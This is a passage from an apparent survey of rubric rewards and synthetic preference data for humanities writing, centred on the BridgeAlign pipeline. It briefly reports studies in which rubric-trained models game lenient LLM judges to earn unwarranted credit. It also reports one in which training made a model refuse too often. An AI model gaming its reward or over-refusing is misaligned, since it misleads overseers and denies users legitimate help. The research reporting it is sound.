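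### Rubric rewards for writing

Rubicon-Preview is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained with rubric rewards on about 5,000 examples. Its developers report that it improved by 5.2 percentage points on "humanities-centric" tasks, which put it 2.4 points ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

In an outside test, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that Rubicon-Preview beat its starting model on several benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat, especially Arena-Hard-v2.0, but did worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows explicit instructions. None of the five benchmarks tests historical or philosophical argument.

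Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, provide better evidence about stories because they asked people. They first trained Qwen3-4B on a fixed rubric. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model did not improve consistently.

Their method makes two changes. First, the judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, compares stories two at a time on a single criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Second, the researchers introduce the criteria gradually, adding one every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria, the newest counts for half and the other three for a sixth each.

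Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the same model before training. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Assuming no ties, two annotators agreed on about 81% of pairs on average, for a kappa of about 0.53. This is close to the agreement among the MFA-trained readers who compared human and machine prose, and far above the agreement among the seven undergraduates who judged stories by reasoning models.

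The result is encouraging because a small model supplied all the training judgements and people preferred the outcome. However, the annotators never compared the new method with a fixed rubric, so the result doesn't show that people would notice the benefit of adding criteria gradually. GPT-5.2 judged each method against the untrained model on a benchmark called FictionBench. A fixed rubric with ordinary scores won 57.5% of comparisons, a fixed rubric with pairwise judgements won 69.6%, and the full method won 73.9%. On these figures, most of the improvement over the fixed rubric with ordinary scores came from comparing stories instead of scoring them one at a time.

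### BridgeAlign's rubric for the humanities and social sciences

Peng and colleagues designed one rubric for texts in all 14 of their HSS domains and used it to choose source texts and to label preference pairs. A judge scores each of 12 criteria from 1 to 5.

| Group | Criteria | Weight of each | Maximum | Minimum score on each for a source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | content accuracy, coherence, grammar, domain relevance | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
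| Applicability | vocabulary richness, knowledge depth, tone and expression, genre focus | 1.0 | 20 | 4 |
| Human-touch | literary diversity, emotionality, thematic depth, humanities creativity | 1.5 | 30 | 3 |

Peng and colleagues give the range of total scores as 0 to 60, but a text with the lowest score on every criterion would still get 12.

The paper's main text requires only the minimum scores in the table, while its appendix also sets a threshold of 45 points. The two rules don't quite match. A text that just meets every minimum gets 10 points for readability, 16 for applicability and 18 for human-touch, a total of 44. The bands above and below have the same one-point gap, because the minimums sum to 54 for the band that starts at 55 and to 30 for the band that starts at 31. A text that just meets the minimums therefore needs one more step on any applicability or human-touch criterion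 to reach the threshold.

The weights matter more. Content accuracy can contribute at most 2.5 points, while literary diversity can contribute 7.5, as much as accuracy and knowledge depth together. A history essay that the judge rates "grossly inaccurate" but otherwise perfect would score 58. The minimum for accuracy would exclude it as a source text, but Peng and colleagues label pairs by total score and mention no such minimum at that stage. A text with the lowest possible accuracy rating loses two points, so it would be preferred to an otherwise equal text that has full marks for accuracy but is one step lower on two human-touch criteria.

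The descriptions of each score also suit some kinds of HSS writing better than others. Literary diversity covers metaphor, flashback and changes of narrative perspective. The prompt includes instructions to consider genre when scoring tone, emotional expression and genre focus, but not literary diversity, so a legal analysis could lose marks for being plainly written. For academic papers, the top score for emotional expression sensibly goes to texts that keep personal emotion to a minimum. The top score for creativity requires "a profound impact on the cultural field", which a judge can't observe by reading a new text. None of the 12 criteria directly concerns whether the evidence supports the conclusion, a basic requirement of an essay in history or economics.

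To validate the rubric, Peng and colleagues gave more than 400 model-written documents to 20 annotators, who independently rated them on every criterion. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that later did the scoring, agreed with the majority of human ratings 86% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed 91% of the time. Peng and colleagues describe the annotators' kappa as high but give no figure.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing whether agreement means the same score or a score within one step. In a test on chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference score exactly on 38% to 58% of judgements, depending on which of four graded criteria it applied, and came within one step on 85% to 93%. Compared with those results, 86% and 91% would be unusually high for exact agreement but ordinary for agreement within one step.

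The validation also used only model-written documents, so it couldn't show whether the judge favoured them over human work. This matters because Peng and colleagues use the rubric to compare web texts with model-written ones, and they suspect that Qwen overrates text from its own model.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge applies the rubric as people do. The rubric itself might still fail to measure good work in these fields. An ablation by Peng and colleagues gives some indirect evidence on whether it does. When they removed the HSS source texts and switched to generic criteria, the trained model's average on tests of emotion, role-playing, writing and social interaction fell from 63.54 to 61.63, while its average on knowledge tests rose from 60.61 to 61.13. Because both the texts and the criteria changed, the drop can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

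### Can anyone state quality before reading?

A rubric can replace a reader's overall judgement only if its author knows in advance what will make an answer good. Some excellent essays break reasonable rules. Suppose a rubric for essays on poverty in Ireland included the criterion "The author states the measures they recommend and argues for them." Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) fails it. His narrator recommends that the poor sell their infants as food, calculates the price, and dismisses sensible measures such as taxing absentee landlords. Revising the essay to meet the criterion would have ruined it, because the satire depends on the narrator staying calm and reasonable throughout.

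Rewording the criterion as "A careful reader can work out which measures the author favours" would allow Swift to pass, but someone had to read Swift, or a writer like him, to see that the first version was too narrow. The new version also requires the judge to recognise irony, which is the kind of interpretive skill that a rubric was supposed to make less necessary.

Defenders can also point out that developers don't have to write the criteria first. Chen, Han and colleagues describe rubrics that developers build by comparing candidate answers and identifying how they differ. This approach gives up the premise that the criteria come first but keeps most of the benefits of a rubric, since people can still inspect and correct the criteria. It takes more work, however, because a good new answer may need a new criterion.

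The practical defence of rubrics is that they need to be right only about most answers, and few answers to essay questions resemble Swift's. This is persuasive for a developer who wants competent essays, but less so for one who wants original work, because training repeatedly lowers the probability of whatever scores poorly on the rubric.

Criteria written in advance can also fail on ordinary answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubric rewards in medicine and science. Strong LLM judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

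Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happens because many criteria require an answer to mention something. Three of the five criteria in the Peel rubric are like this, and a model could meet all three by adding a sentence on each cause to any essay. Adding criteria that penalize errors, padding and irrelevance would probably help, but developers have to discover which faults the rubric leaves out, and the model may develop new ones during training. The evidence comes from LLM judges in technical fields, so it shows how a rubric can fail but not how often this happens in HSS.

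### Do the criteria add up?

The rubric formula lets a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. Sometimes that is reasonable, since a historian might forgive a dull opening for the sake of a good argument, but no amount of elegance makes up for invented evidence. A developer can handle such cases by requiring a minimum score, as Peng and colleagues do for source texts. Once every text has full marks for accuracy, the low weight on accuracy no longer matters. This works only if the developer applies the minimum wherever the rubric decides between texts.

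Weights are a harder problem because small changes can reverse a result. If the Peel rubric made weighing the causes essential and mentioning the League optional, both replies would score 0.64. Giving every criterion the same weight is also a choice. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores feedback on student essays with 166 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria in four groups: coverage, evidence, faithfulness and safety. Each group's influence therefore depends on how many criteria it contains, and splitting one criterion into three would triple its weight.

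Motwani and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that improving stories on one criterion doesn't always improve their overall quality. They trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around 100 steps and then declined. In their main results, rubric scores also didn't match direct comparisons. When Claude 4.5 Opus scored stories against a rubric, the trained model got 40.0 out of 100 and the untrained one got 40.8. But when Claude compared the stories directly, it chose the trained model's stories 59.2% of the time.

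The best response is to keep the criteria but stop summing their scores. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted formula brittle, and in their tests a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one rating produced better results overall. Such a judge could notice that Reply B leaves out the League because its argument doesn't need it.

That flexibility makes the overall rating harder to check, since nobody can recalculate it or see which criterion decided it. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend judging each criterion separately because, when a judge considers several at once, a good impression on one can raise its scores on the others, which teachers know as the halo effect. A developer therefore has to choose between a sum of separate scores, which may misrepresent the whole, and an overall rating, in which the judgment of one criterion may affect the others.

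### Can a judge apply each criterion reliably?

A single verdict on whether Reply B states Peel's belief in free trade was enough to change the winner. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training exploits errors in such verdicts. At regular checkpoints, they asked three stronger judges from different companies whether the model deserved the credit it had just started to receive on particular criteria.

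GPT-4o-mini had seemed an adequate judge at first, agreeing with the majority of the three stronger judges on 83% of criteria in medicine. But all three rejected 39% of the new credits it gave early in training, and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. In about a third of the errors, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, as in the lenient reading of Reply B. In another third, it accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion.

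A stronger judge helps a lot. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of new credits that all three judges rejected stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Peng and colleagues also face less of this danger than they would with reinforcement learning, because they use the rubric to label a fixed dataset, and the model being trained never writes answers for the judge to score.

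Criteria that call for critical judgement are harder to apply than those that require an answer to cover certain points. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score AI-written research reports on 931 criteria. The two judges' verdicts differed on 27.9% of judgements about critical analysis, but on only about 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into detail. HSS criteria such as weighing the causes resemble critical analysis, so the criteria that matter most to a historian may be the ones judges apply least consistently.

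Examples of correct marking can help a little. In a chemistry grading test, showing Gemini five examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. Judges often confuse neighbouring scores on graded scales, so Jin and colleagues have the judge explain why an essay doesn't deserve the next score up or down.

A defender of rubrics can also argue that an imperfect rubric is better than none. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped LLM judges of every size pick the better of two medical answers, and helped small judges most. However, the researchers made the worse answers by editing good ones, which may have introduced faults that are easy to catch with a checklist. On the creative-writing pairs in the *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge* study, written criteria barely changed the judges' accuracy.

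Comparing two answers on each criterion may be more reliable than scoring them separately. When Motwani and colleagues replaced comparisons with ordinary scores but kept the gradual introduction of criteria, the win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. On HealthBench, the same change reduced the gain only from 14.6% to 13.4%. They attribute the difference to the kind of criteria each benchmark uses. A judge can check whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment without seeing another answer, but the clarity of a plot is a matter of degree. How well a reply weighs causes is also a matter of degree, so a developer would probably do better to have the judge compare the two replies about Peel on that criterion. Each comparison then produces a preference pair and a record of the quality compared.

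## Synthetic preference pairs: the BridgeAlign pipeline

A developer can also have a language model write the essays, score them with a rubric and label the pairs. BridgeAlign (Peng et al., July 2026) does this for 14 HSS domains. It turned 30 million web documents into 210,000 preference pairs in about 2,400 GPU hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, each pair costs about three cents, compared with about $3 in StoryAlign.

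### From web pages to source texts

The documents come from SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens. Peng and colleagues dropped the data from programming sites, kept all the books, academic papers and Wikipedia articles, and sampled 10% of the general web pages. From this set, they kept only texts of 200 to 4,000 tokens and used software to remove spam and duplicates. A language model then assigned each text to one of the 14 domains or rejected it if it fit none.

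The model then scored about 15 million documents against the 12-criterion rubric, and 1.37 million (9%) reached the threshold for a source text, according to the paper's corpus statistics. Those averaged about 3,100 tokens, three times the length of documents in the band just below. Good long essays may be more common online than good short ones, or the model may overrate long ones. The preferred answers in the finished dataset average about 2,200 tokens, so a model trained on it would learn little about writing short replies like the two about Peel.

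The model also removed menus, advertisements and repeated paragraphs from each source text, so the human texts in BridgeAlign are model-edited.

One of them reviews a recital by the pianist Nicolas Hodges, who played *Serynade*, a half-hour piece by the composer Helmut Lachenmann, and two works by Schumann. The reviewer found Hodges more persuasive in the Schumann, thought the length of the Lachenmann could "grate slightly", and complained of too much pedal.

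### Writing the instruction backwards

A preference pair needs a prompt, but a concert review on a website doesn't come with one. Instruction inversion supplies one by having a model read the text and write an instruction that it could answer. Other developers had already used this method for instruction tuning, because good human texts are much easier to find than good human answers to prompts.

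BridgeAlign's inversion prompt requires the text's domain, genre, length, thesis, key points, structure and narrative voice, along with a persona for the writer. For the recital review, the model addressed its instruction to "a discerning classical music critic". The instruction was to write an essay arguing that a performer's mastery lies in balancing hypnotic repetition with dynamic nuance, and discussing a Lachenmann sonata and Schumann's *Fantasie* op. 17 and *Arabeske* op. 18. The essay was to be about 424 tokens, the length of the human review. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote 593 tokens, 40% more than requested.

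In the last step, a consistency check, the model compares the two texts. An instruction passes if the texts share their core content and the instruction covers that content without referring to the source.

The recital instruction should have failed this check for two reasons. It leaves out the pianist's name, although the check requires key figures, and it contains the phrase "matching the length of the original document", although the check forbids the word "original". The second problem comes from the inversion prompt, which requires that phrase but also bans references to a source text. A strict check would therefore have rejected almost every instruction that followed the prompt.

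Yet the model's answer names Hodges and *Serynade*, mentions the half-hour length, repeats the reviewer's image of fingers "caressing" the soft notes, and makes the same complaint about the pedal. The model might have produced the title of the Lachenmann piece without being given it, but not the complaint. Either the published instruction is incomplete or the model was given the human review. If it was given the review, its answer is a rewrite of that review, and the training prompt lacks information that a writer would need to produce either text.

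The answer also adds musical details that the review doesn't contain, such as a "relentless oscillation between minor and major keys". It says Hodges varied each repetition enough to prevent monotony, but the reviewer found the repetition wearing. These inventions are serious faults because a review reports what the reviewer heard in the hall. BridgeAlign's scoring prompt contains only the text and its domain, so the judge could not compare the answer with the review or detect that the answer ran over the limit.

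Because of inversion, BridgeAlign's pairs also can't show which of two interpretations is better, only which of two texts develops the same interpretation better. The instruction states the thesis, and the consistency check requires the same core content, so both texts have to argue the same case. An instruction written backwards from Reply B, for example, would tell the writer to argue that the blight explains the timing of Peel's decision better than his reason for it. Reply A would then lose for ignoring the request.

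### Three ways to label a pair

Each instruction now has a human-written text and a model-written text. Peng and colleagues compared three ways of turning these texts into preference pairs, and used DPO with the same settings for each.

**H-MPO** (human–model preference optimization) always marks the human text as chosen, so the original review beats the model's version.

**RubricPO** scores both texts on the 12 criteria and marks the one with the higher total as chosen. The model's text scored higher in 77.6% of cases and the human text in 15.7%; the rest were ties. RubricPO therefore reverses most of H-MPO's labels.

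**BridgePO** also takes the higher-scoring text as chosen, but pairs it with a weakened version of itself. The model rewrites the text to lower its scores for literary diversity, emotional expression, thematic depth and creativity, while keeping its grammar, facts and main arguments. Peng and colleagues call the result a transitional document and keep it only if its score is within a set margin of the chosen text's.

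The weakened review of the recital doesn't follow this plan closely. Its claims about the concert differ from those in both earlier texts, although the method was supposed to keep the content the same. It drops all criticism of the playing, and it describes "introspective, bell-like chords" in the second movement of the *Fantasie*, where the human reviewer heard virtuosity and panache. Its style isn't especially plain either, since it calls the Lachenmann "a labyrinth of dissonance and fragmentation".

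### Why human-against-model pairs teach the source

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which policy minimises the DPO loss for a given dataset:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the probabilities of text $y$ among the chosen and the rejected answers to prompt $x$. Under H-MPO, the chosen answers are human web texts, and Qwen wrote the rejected ones. The ratio therefore measures how much more likely a text is to come from the web than from Qwen, which is also what a machine-text detector estimates. Quality affects the ratio only to the extent that it differs between the two sources.

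With BridgeAlign's $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent is 10. Suppose two answers are alike except for a turn of phrase that makes one twice as likely among the human texts as among Qwen's. The formula multiplies that answer's probability, relative to the other's, by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Training stops long before this optimum, and the formula assumes that chosen and rejected texts are independent draws, so 1,024 indicates the direction of the change but is not a realistic estimate of its size.

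Peng and colleagues suspect that H-MPO exploits superficial signs of a text's source because its training loss fell faster than RubricPO's. H-MPO lowered Qwen3-8B's average on human-preference tests from 62.04 to 60.53, which makes it unlikely that the loss fell quickly because the human texts were plainly better.

Other projects have had similar trouble, including StoryAlign with its human-against-machine pairs. In safety training, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using human-written refusals as the chosen answers. The model assigned this wording very low probability, and training towards it made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. Refusals written by the model itself did not have these effects. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that DPO can also make a model depend on a cue that reliably marks the right answer. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, on about 62%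 of 300 multiple-choice questions, a Qwen3 model gave its highest score to the option marked by a misleading cue. This test measured only the scores for the option letters, so the model's full answers might have been less affected.

RubricPO weakens the source cue but doesn't remove it. Excluding ties, the model's text wins 83% of the time. A model that learned only to recognise the source could therefore reduce its loss from 0.69 to about 0.45, whereas under H-MPO it could approach zero. RubricPO also reverses the cue, which now favours text like Qwen's own. Qwen3-8B therefore has to change less, which may partly explain why RubricPO did less harm.

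In BridgePO, Qwen writes every rejected text and most of the chosen ones, so a text's source is a weak clue to its label. But the weakening prompt introduces a new cue by telling Qwen to use fewer rhetorical devices, more direct expression and a restrained tone. By Pan and colleagues' formula, the trained model should learn to avoid these qualities. The prompt also calls for less in-depth argument, which does lower quality, but a legal opinion or an economic report should be direct and restrained. The prompt does tell Qwen to keep a tone that suits the genre, which should limit the damage.

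### The case for near-boundary pairs

BridgePO uses near-boundary pairs, whose two answers are close in quality. Such pairs may be more useful than pairs with a large quality gap, partly because they hold more features constant, as a controlled experiment does. A model can distinguish a polished essay from broken web text in many ways, few of which involve argument. If two essays share their facts, structure and grammar, the remaining differences are the ones the developer wants the model to learn.

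Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) give a mathematical reason in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. DPO scales its update for each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin between the model's implicit rewards for the two answers. This weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero but only about 0.05 when it is 3, so a pair contributes little if the model already separates its answers by a wide margin. Qi and colleagues used an aligned model to select the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins in each of four datasets. Training on these pairs gave better results than five other selection methods, and beat training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of cases.

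The update depends on how differently the two texts would change the model, as well as on the pair's weight. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. A pair of identical texts would also have a weight of 0.5, but its update would be zero. The mathematics therefore supports using pairs that are close but still differ in something worth learning.

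*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on pairs of answers with similar ratings can give worse results. The researchers divided UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, into three groups by the gap between the ratings that language models had given the two answers, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The pairs with the largest gaps gave the best results and those with the smallest gaps the worst.

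Pang and colleagues attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of both answers, including the chosen one. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. The close pairs did help in ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one.

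The two studies measure closeness differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. A small gap between two ratings often means the label is doubtful, since another judge might have reversed it. There is more reason to trust BridgePO's labels, because a model made one text worse on purpose. But Peng and colleagues don't report any test of whether human readers also find the weakened texts worse. The recital example gives some reason to doubt that they do, since the weakened review is 10% over the requested length and the model's first version is 40% over, and some readers would choose the weakened review because it is closer to that length.

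Pan and colleagues found that the chosen texts matter much more than the rejected ones. When they held the chosen texts fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, DPO's results changed little. RubricPO and BridgePO select their chosen texts by the same rule and differ mainly in their rejected texts, so given this finding, we would expect them to score similarly.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Peng and colleagues tested each trained model on 17 benchmarks that produce 20 scores. Nine measure what they call human preference, and the other 11 cover knowledge, instruction following and reading. SynthQuestions performed best among the ten datasets they compared with BridgeAlign's. Their human evaluation compared BridgeAlign with Self-Rewarding, in which a model scores its own answers.

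| Training data | Human preference | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B as released) | 62.04 | 59.61 | 60.70 |
| H-MPO | 60.53 | 60.29 | 60.40 |
| RubricPO | 63.54 | 60.61 | 61.93 |
| Self-Rewarding, second round | 63.78 | 60.80 | 62.14 |
| SynthQuestions | 64.64 | 60.55 | 62.39 |
| BridgePO | 65.35 | 61.17 | 63.05 |
| BridgePO, model's text always chosen | 63.11 | 60.50 | 61.67 |
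| BridgePO, human text always chosen | 62.12 | 60.63 | 61.30 |

BridgePO scored 2.35 points higher than the released model and 0.66 points higher than SynthQuestions. It also beat RubricPO by 1.12 points, which suggests that the rejected texts matter more than Pan and colleagues found.

This improvement is hard to attribute to near-boundary pairs, because the variants in the last two rows also pair a text with its weakened version, yet both score below RubricPO. The variant that always chooses the model's text scores 1.38 points below BridgePO, although the two should share roughly four-fifths of their pairs because the model's text usually has the higher rubric score.

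Peng and colleagues explain that choosing the better text before weakening it is more robust. Doing so changes only about one pair in six, so the gap is surprisingly large. Some of it may be due to chance, since they averaged repeated runs of the LLM-judged tests but don't report repeated training runs. BridgePO also leads the variant by 6 points on IQuiz, a multiple-choice test of social understanding. Almost all IQuiz scores are multiples of 1.25, which suggests that the test has only 80 questions, so the lead would be about five questions.

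The size of the dataset doesn't explain BridgePO's lead over Self-Rewarding. BridgePO's 210,000 pairs contain more text, but BridgePO still scored higher (62.57 to 62.14) when both were trained on about the same number of tokens.

Scores rose quickly over the first 38,000 pairs and slowly afterwards, though the paper's discussion of limitations puts the turning point at about 51,000. Writing and emotion scores peaked early and then fell slightly. The overall average rose from 62.57 to 63.05 in the last quarter of training, and about three-quarters of that rise came from the two social tests, one of which is IQuiz. If 40,000 to 50,000 pairs are enough, a developer could consider paying people to produce them. LitBench's training set of human votes is about that size.

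### The human comparison and the HSS ablation

Three annotators compared BridgePO's answers with Self-Rewarding's on 120 prompts from the human-preference benchmarks, without knowing which model had written which. By majority vote, BridgePO won 50% of the comparisons, tied 19% and lost 31%. Excluding ties, it had about 60 wins and 37 losses. Evenly matched models would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

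The human annotators' votes are the best evidence that BridgePO's gains aren't just a product of LLM judges, but the choice of opponent favors BridgePO. Peng and colleagues chose Self-Rewarding as the strongest rival, although SynthQuestions has a higher overall average and leads Self-Rewarding by 0.86 points on human preference. The annotators also didn't compare BridgePO with RubricPO or the released Qwen3-8B, so their votes don't show whether the weakened texts helped. The paper doesn't describe the annotators' training in HSS subjects or report how often they agreed.

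Removing the HSS source texts and criteria from RubricPO lowered its human-preference average to 61.63 but slightly raised its knowledge average. Scores fell by 2.64 points on social tests, 2.31 on role-play, 1.78 on writing and 0.98 on emotion. Peng and colleagues couldn't run the same ablation on BridgePO because its weakening step relies on the HSS criteria.

The fall in human-preference scores shows that the HSS texts and criteria together helped this pipeline, but not that high scores on these tests require HSS data. SynthQuestions, a general dataset, scored 64.64 on human preference, more than a point above RubricPO with all its HSS material. The generic version of RubricPO also scored below the released Qwen3-8B, so it may be a poor example of general preference data.

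### One model as writer and judge

Qwen3-30B-A3B scored the texts it had written above the human ones in 77.6% of cases. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may score its own writing too highly. They cite noise in the web texts as another cause, but don't separate the two effects.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related bias, in which a judge gives a model inflated scores because the judge is related to the generator of that model's training data. The judge and the generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. In each case, the trained model picks up habits of style and format that the judge already favours.

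To measure this, Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on answers from different generators and had each generator judge the copies against one another. Suppose GPT-4o picks the copy trained on its own answers 60% of the time, and Gemini picks that copy 40% of the time. GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the 50% average, so the leakage for that copy is 20%. The published score is the average of the two copies' leakage.

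| Relation or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model generates and judges | 23.6% |
| Judge from the same family and series | 8.9% |
| Judge from the same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but trained with DPO on its preferences | 5.2% |

The scores in the table come from Mistral-7B copies with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as generators. Pairing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 produced almost no leakage, so the amount of leakage depends on the models. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics questions, and larger on subjective ones, such as writing. HSS is therefore among the fields most exposed to leakage.

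BridgeAlign's final scores are fairly safe from this problem. Claude and Llama models judged its benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 judged a separate test. None of these belongs to the Qwen family. Llama 3.3 judged the role-play tests, where leakage would have favoured SynthQuestions because a Llama model generated it, but BridgePO still scored higher, 72.20 to 70.92.

The labels are more exposed to bias because the same model wrote and scored the texts. This bias is self-preference, which is more direct than leakage through a trained model. The rubric scores of ordinary model answers suggest how strong it could be. On 10,000 requests from outside HSS, an LLM judge gave the released Qwen3-8B an average of 56.21 out of 60, while only about 2% of the web documents reached the band that starts at 55. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since many web pages are badly written. But the published figures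 imply that the model's answers earned about 29.9 of the 30 points available for readability and applicability. With scores this close to the maximum, the judge can hardly distinguish good answers from very good ones, and BridgePO raised the average total only to 56.63.

BridgePO avoids some of the bias because Qwen usually wrote both texts in a pair. But the rubric still determines which text is preferred, and in about five cases out of six that text is Qwen's. The model being trained therefore learns mostly from Qwen's examples of good writing, and the human texts serve mainly as material for the instructions.

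Telling a judge about the bias may not help. In Li, Sun and colleagues' tests, judges couldn't reliably recognise the output of models trained on their own answers, and a prompt meant to reduce the bias made it slightly worse. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples worked much better, cutting their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Rewriting answers to remove stylistic features also reduced leakage, but this would suit HSS poorly, because judges there should often assess style. A simple check for BridgeAlign would be to have GPT-4.1 score a sample of the human and model texts, since Peng and colleagues had already used it with this rubric.

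### What the tests and the data leave out

BridgePO raised Qwen3-8B's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, from 73.58 to 81.63, but this gain has little to do with BridgeAlign. All ten rival datasets raised the score to between 81.2 and 82.0, and even H-MPO raised it to 81.0. Perhaps any preference training changes the format of the model's answers in a way that improves CoQA scores. Without CoQA, BridgePO's overall gain falls from 2.35 points to 2.05, and H-MPO's loss grows from 0.30 to 0.71.

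The human-preference benchmarks cover emotion, role-play, writing and social understanding. None focuses on legal, historical or philosophical argument, and scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions in the humanities and social sciences barely changed. One of the writing tests, Judgemark-v2, measures how well a model grades creative writing, which is closer to what a reward model must do. BridgePO raised that score from 64.61 to 65.65, while Magpie-Air, a general dataset, reached 65.48.

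The mismatch is greatest in history, which supplies the most pairs of any domain (nearly 50,000, or 23.7%). Philosophy supplies 6.4%, law 3.9% and geography 0.5% (1,044 pairs). Peng and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the amount of text available online and leave tests of separate domains to future work. Nobody yet knows whether the history pairs make a model better at writing history, or whether geography has enough pairs.

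Peng and colleagues promise to release their data, code and models. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public release or independent replication. If the 210,000 pairs were released, historians and lawyers could check a sample of the labels in their own fields and see whether the faults in the recital example are common.

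## When readers disagree: taste, culture and contested questions

Historians who checked BridgeAlign's labels would sometimes disagree with one another as well as with the labels. Suppose ten of them compare the two replies about Peel's motives. Seven choose Reply B, which weighs the causes of his decision, and three choose Reply A, which lists them. How a developer should treat the three choices of Reply A depends on the historians' reasons for making them.

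### Four causes of disagreement

Readers may disagree because some of them were careless. Someone who skims both replies, or clicks at random to finish sooner, produces labels unrelated to either text.

The task may also have been ambiguous, because "Which reply is better?" doesn't specify who will read the reply. The same judge might choose reply A for a pupil revising for an exam and reply B for a university seminar.

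Judges who understand the task in the same way can still disagree because their tastes differ. Some prefer a tidy list and others an argument, and neither group is mistaken.

Judges can also hold different values or belong to different schools of thought. One who believes that economic interests drive politics may reject B because it explains repeal through one minister's career and never mentions the manufacturers behind the Anti-Corn Law League. Unlike someone who likes lists, she can give reasons for her choice, and she thinks the other seven are wrong.

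| Cause | Evidence for it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | judges fail attention tests or contradict themselves on a repeated pair | removing their labels |
| Ambiguous task | judges agree once the instructions name a purpose and an audience | rewriting the request or the instructions |
| Taste | each judge is consistent and cites what he or she enjoys | recording who chose what |
| Values or schools of thought | each judge is consistent and gives reasons meant to persuade the others | keeping the reasons and the rival positions |

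Most of this evidence requires several judges for each pair or several verdicts from each judge, and many datasets have neither. In the story study, seven readers judged every pair and their agreement was close to chance, but even those judgments couldn't show whether the readers disagreed because their tastes differed or because they skimmed.

### What the Bradley-Terry model does with a 70:30 split

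The Bradley-Terry model treats all four causes alike. Suppose 70% of readers choose answer A over answer B. If $d$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the average loss is

$$L(d) = -0.7\,\log \sigma(d) - 0.3\,\log \sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.7$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$. That gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The gap is 0.85 whether every reader wavers, choosing A 70% of the time, or 70% of readers are certain of A and the rest are certain of B. Showing the same pair to each reader twice distinguishes the two cases, because wavering readers would repeat their own verdict only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while readers who are certain would always repeat theirs. Adding readers doesn't help, because two different readers agree 58% of the time in both cases.

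Training a language model on this reward can then make it give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by $\exp(d/\beta)$, which here equals $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model writes the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model writes A 70% of the time, matching the share of readers who prefer it. With BridgeAlign's $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds become about 4,800 to 1. Training usually stops well short of that optimum, but it moves the model towards dropping an answer that three in ten readers prefer.

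The split also limits accuracy. A reward model that doesn't know who is reading has to rank the two answers the same way for everyone, so on a 70:30 pair it can match at most 70% of readers. Real datasets contain pairs with many different splits. If two randomly chosen readers agree on a share $a$ of the pairs, no single ranking can match individual readers more often than

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{a - 1/2}{2}}$$

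When readers agree 58% of the time, the highest possible accuracy in predicting one reader's choice is 70%. This limit is about 64% for the undergraduates who judged stories and agreed 53.9% of the time, and about 93% for the two psychotherapists who agreed on 87% of counselling replies. A benchmark that counts the majority verdict of many readers as correct has a higher limit, so disagreement among readers is a weaker excuse for a low score there.

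### Everyday subjective questions

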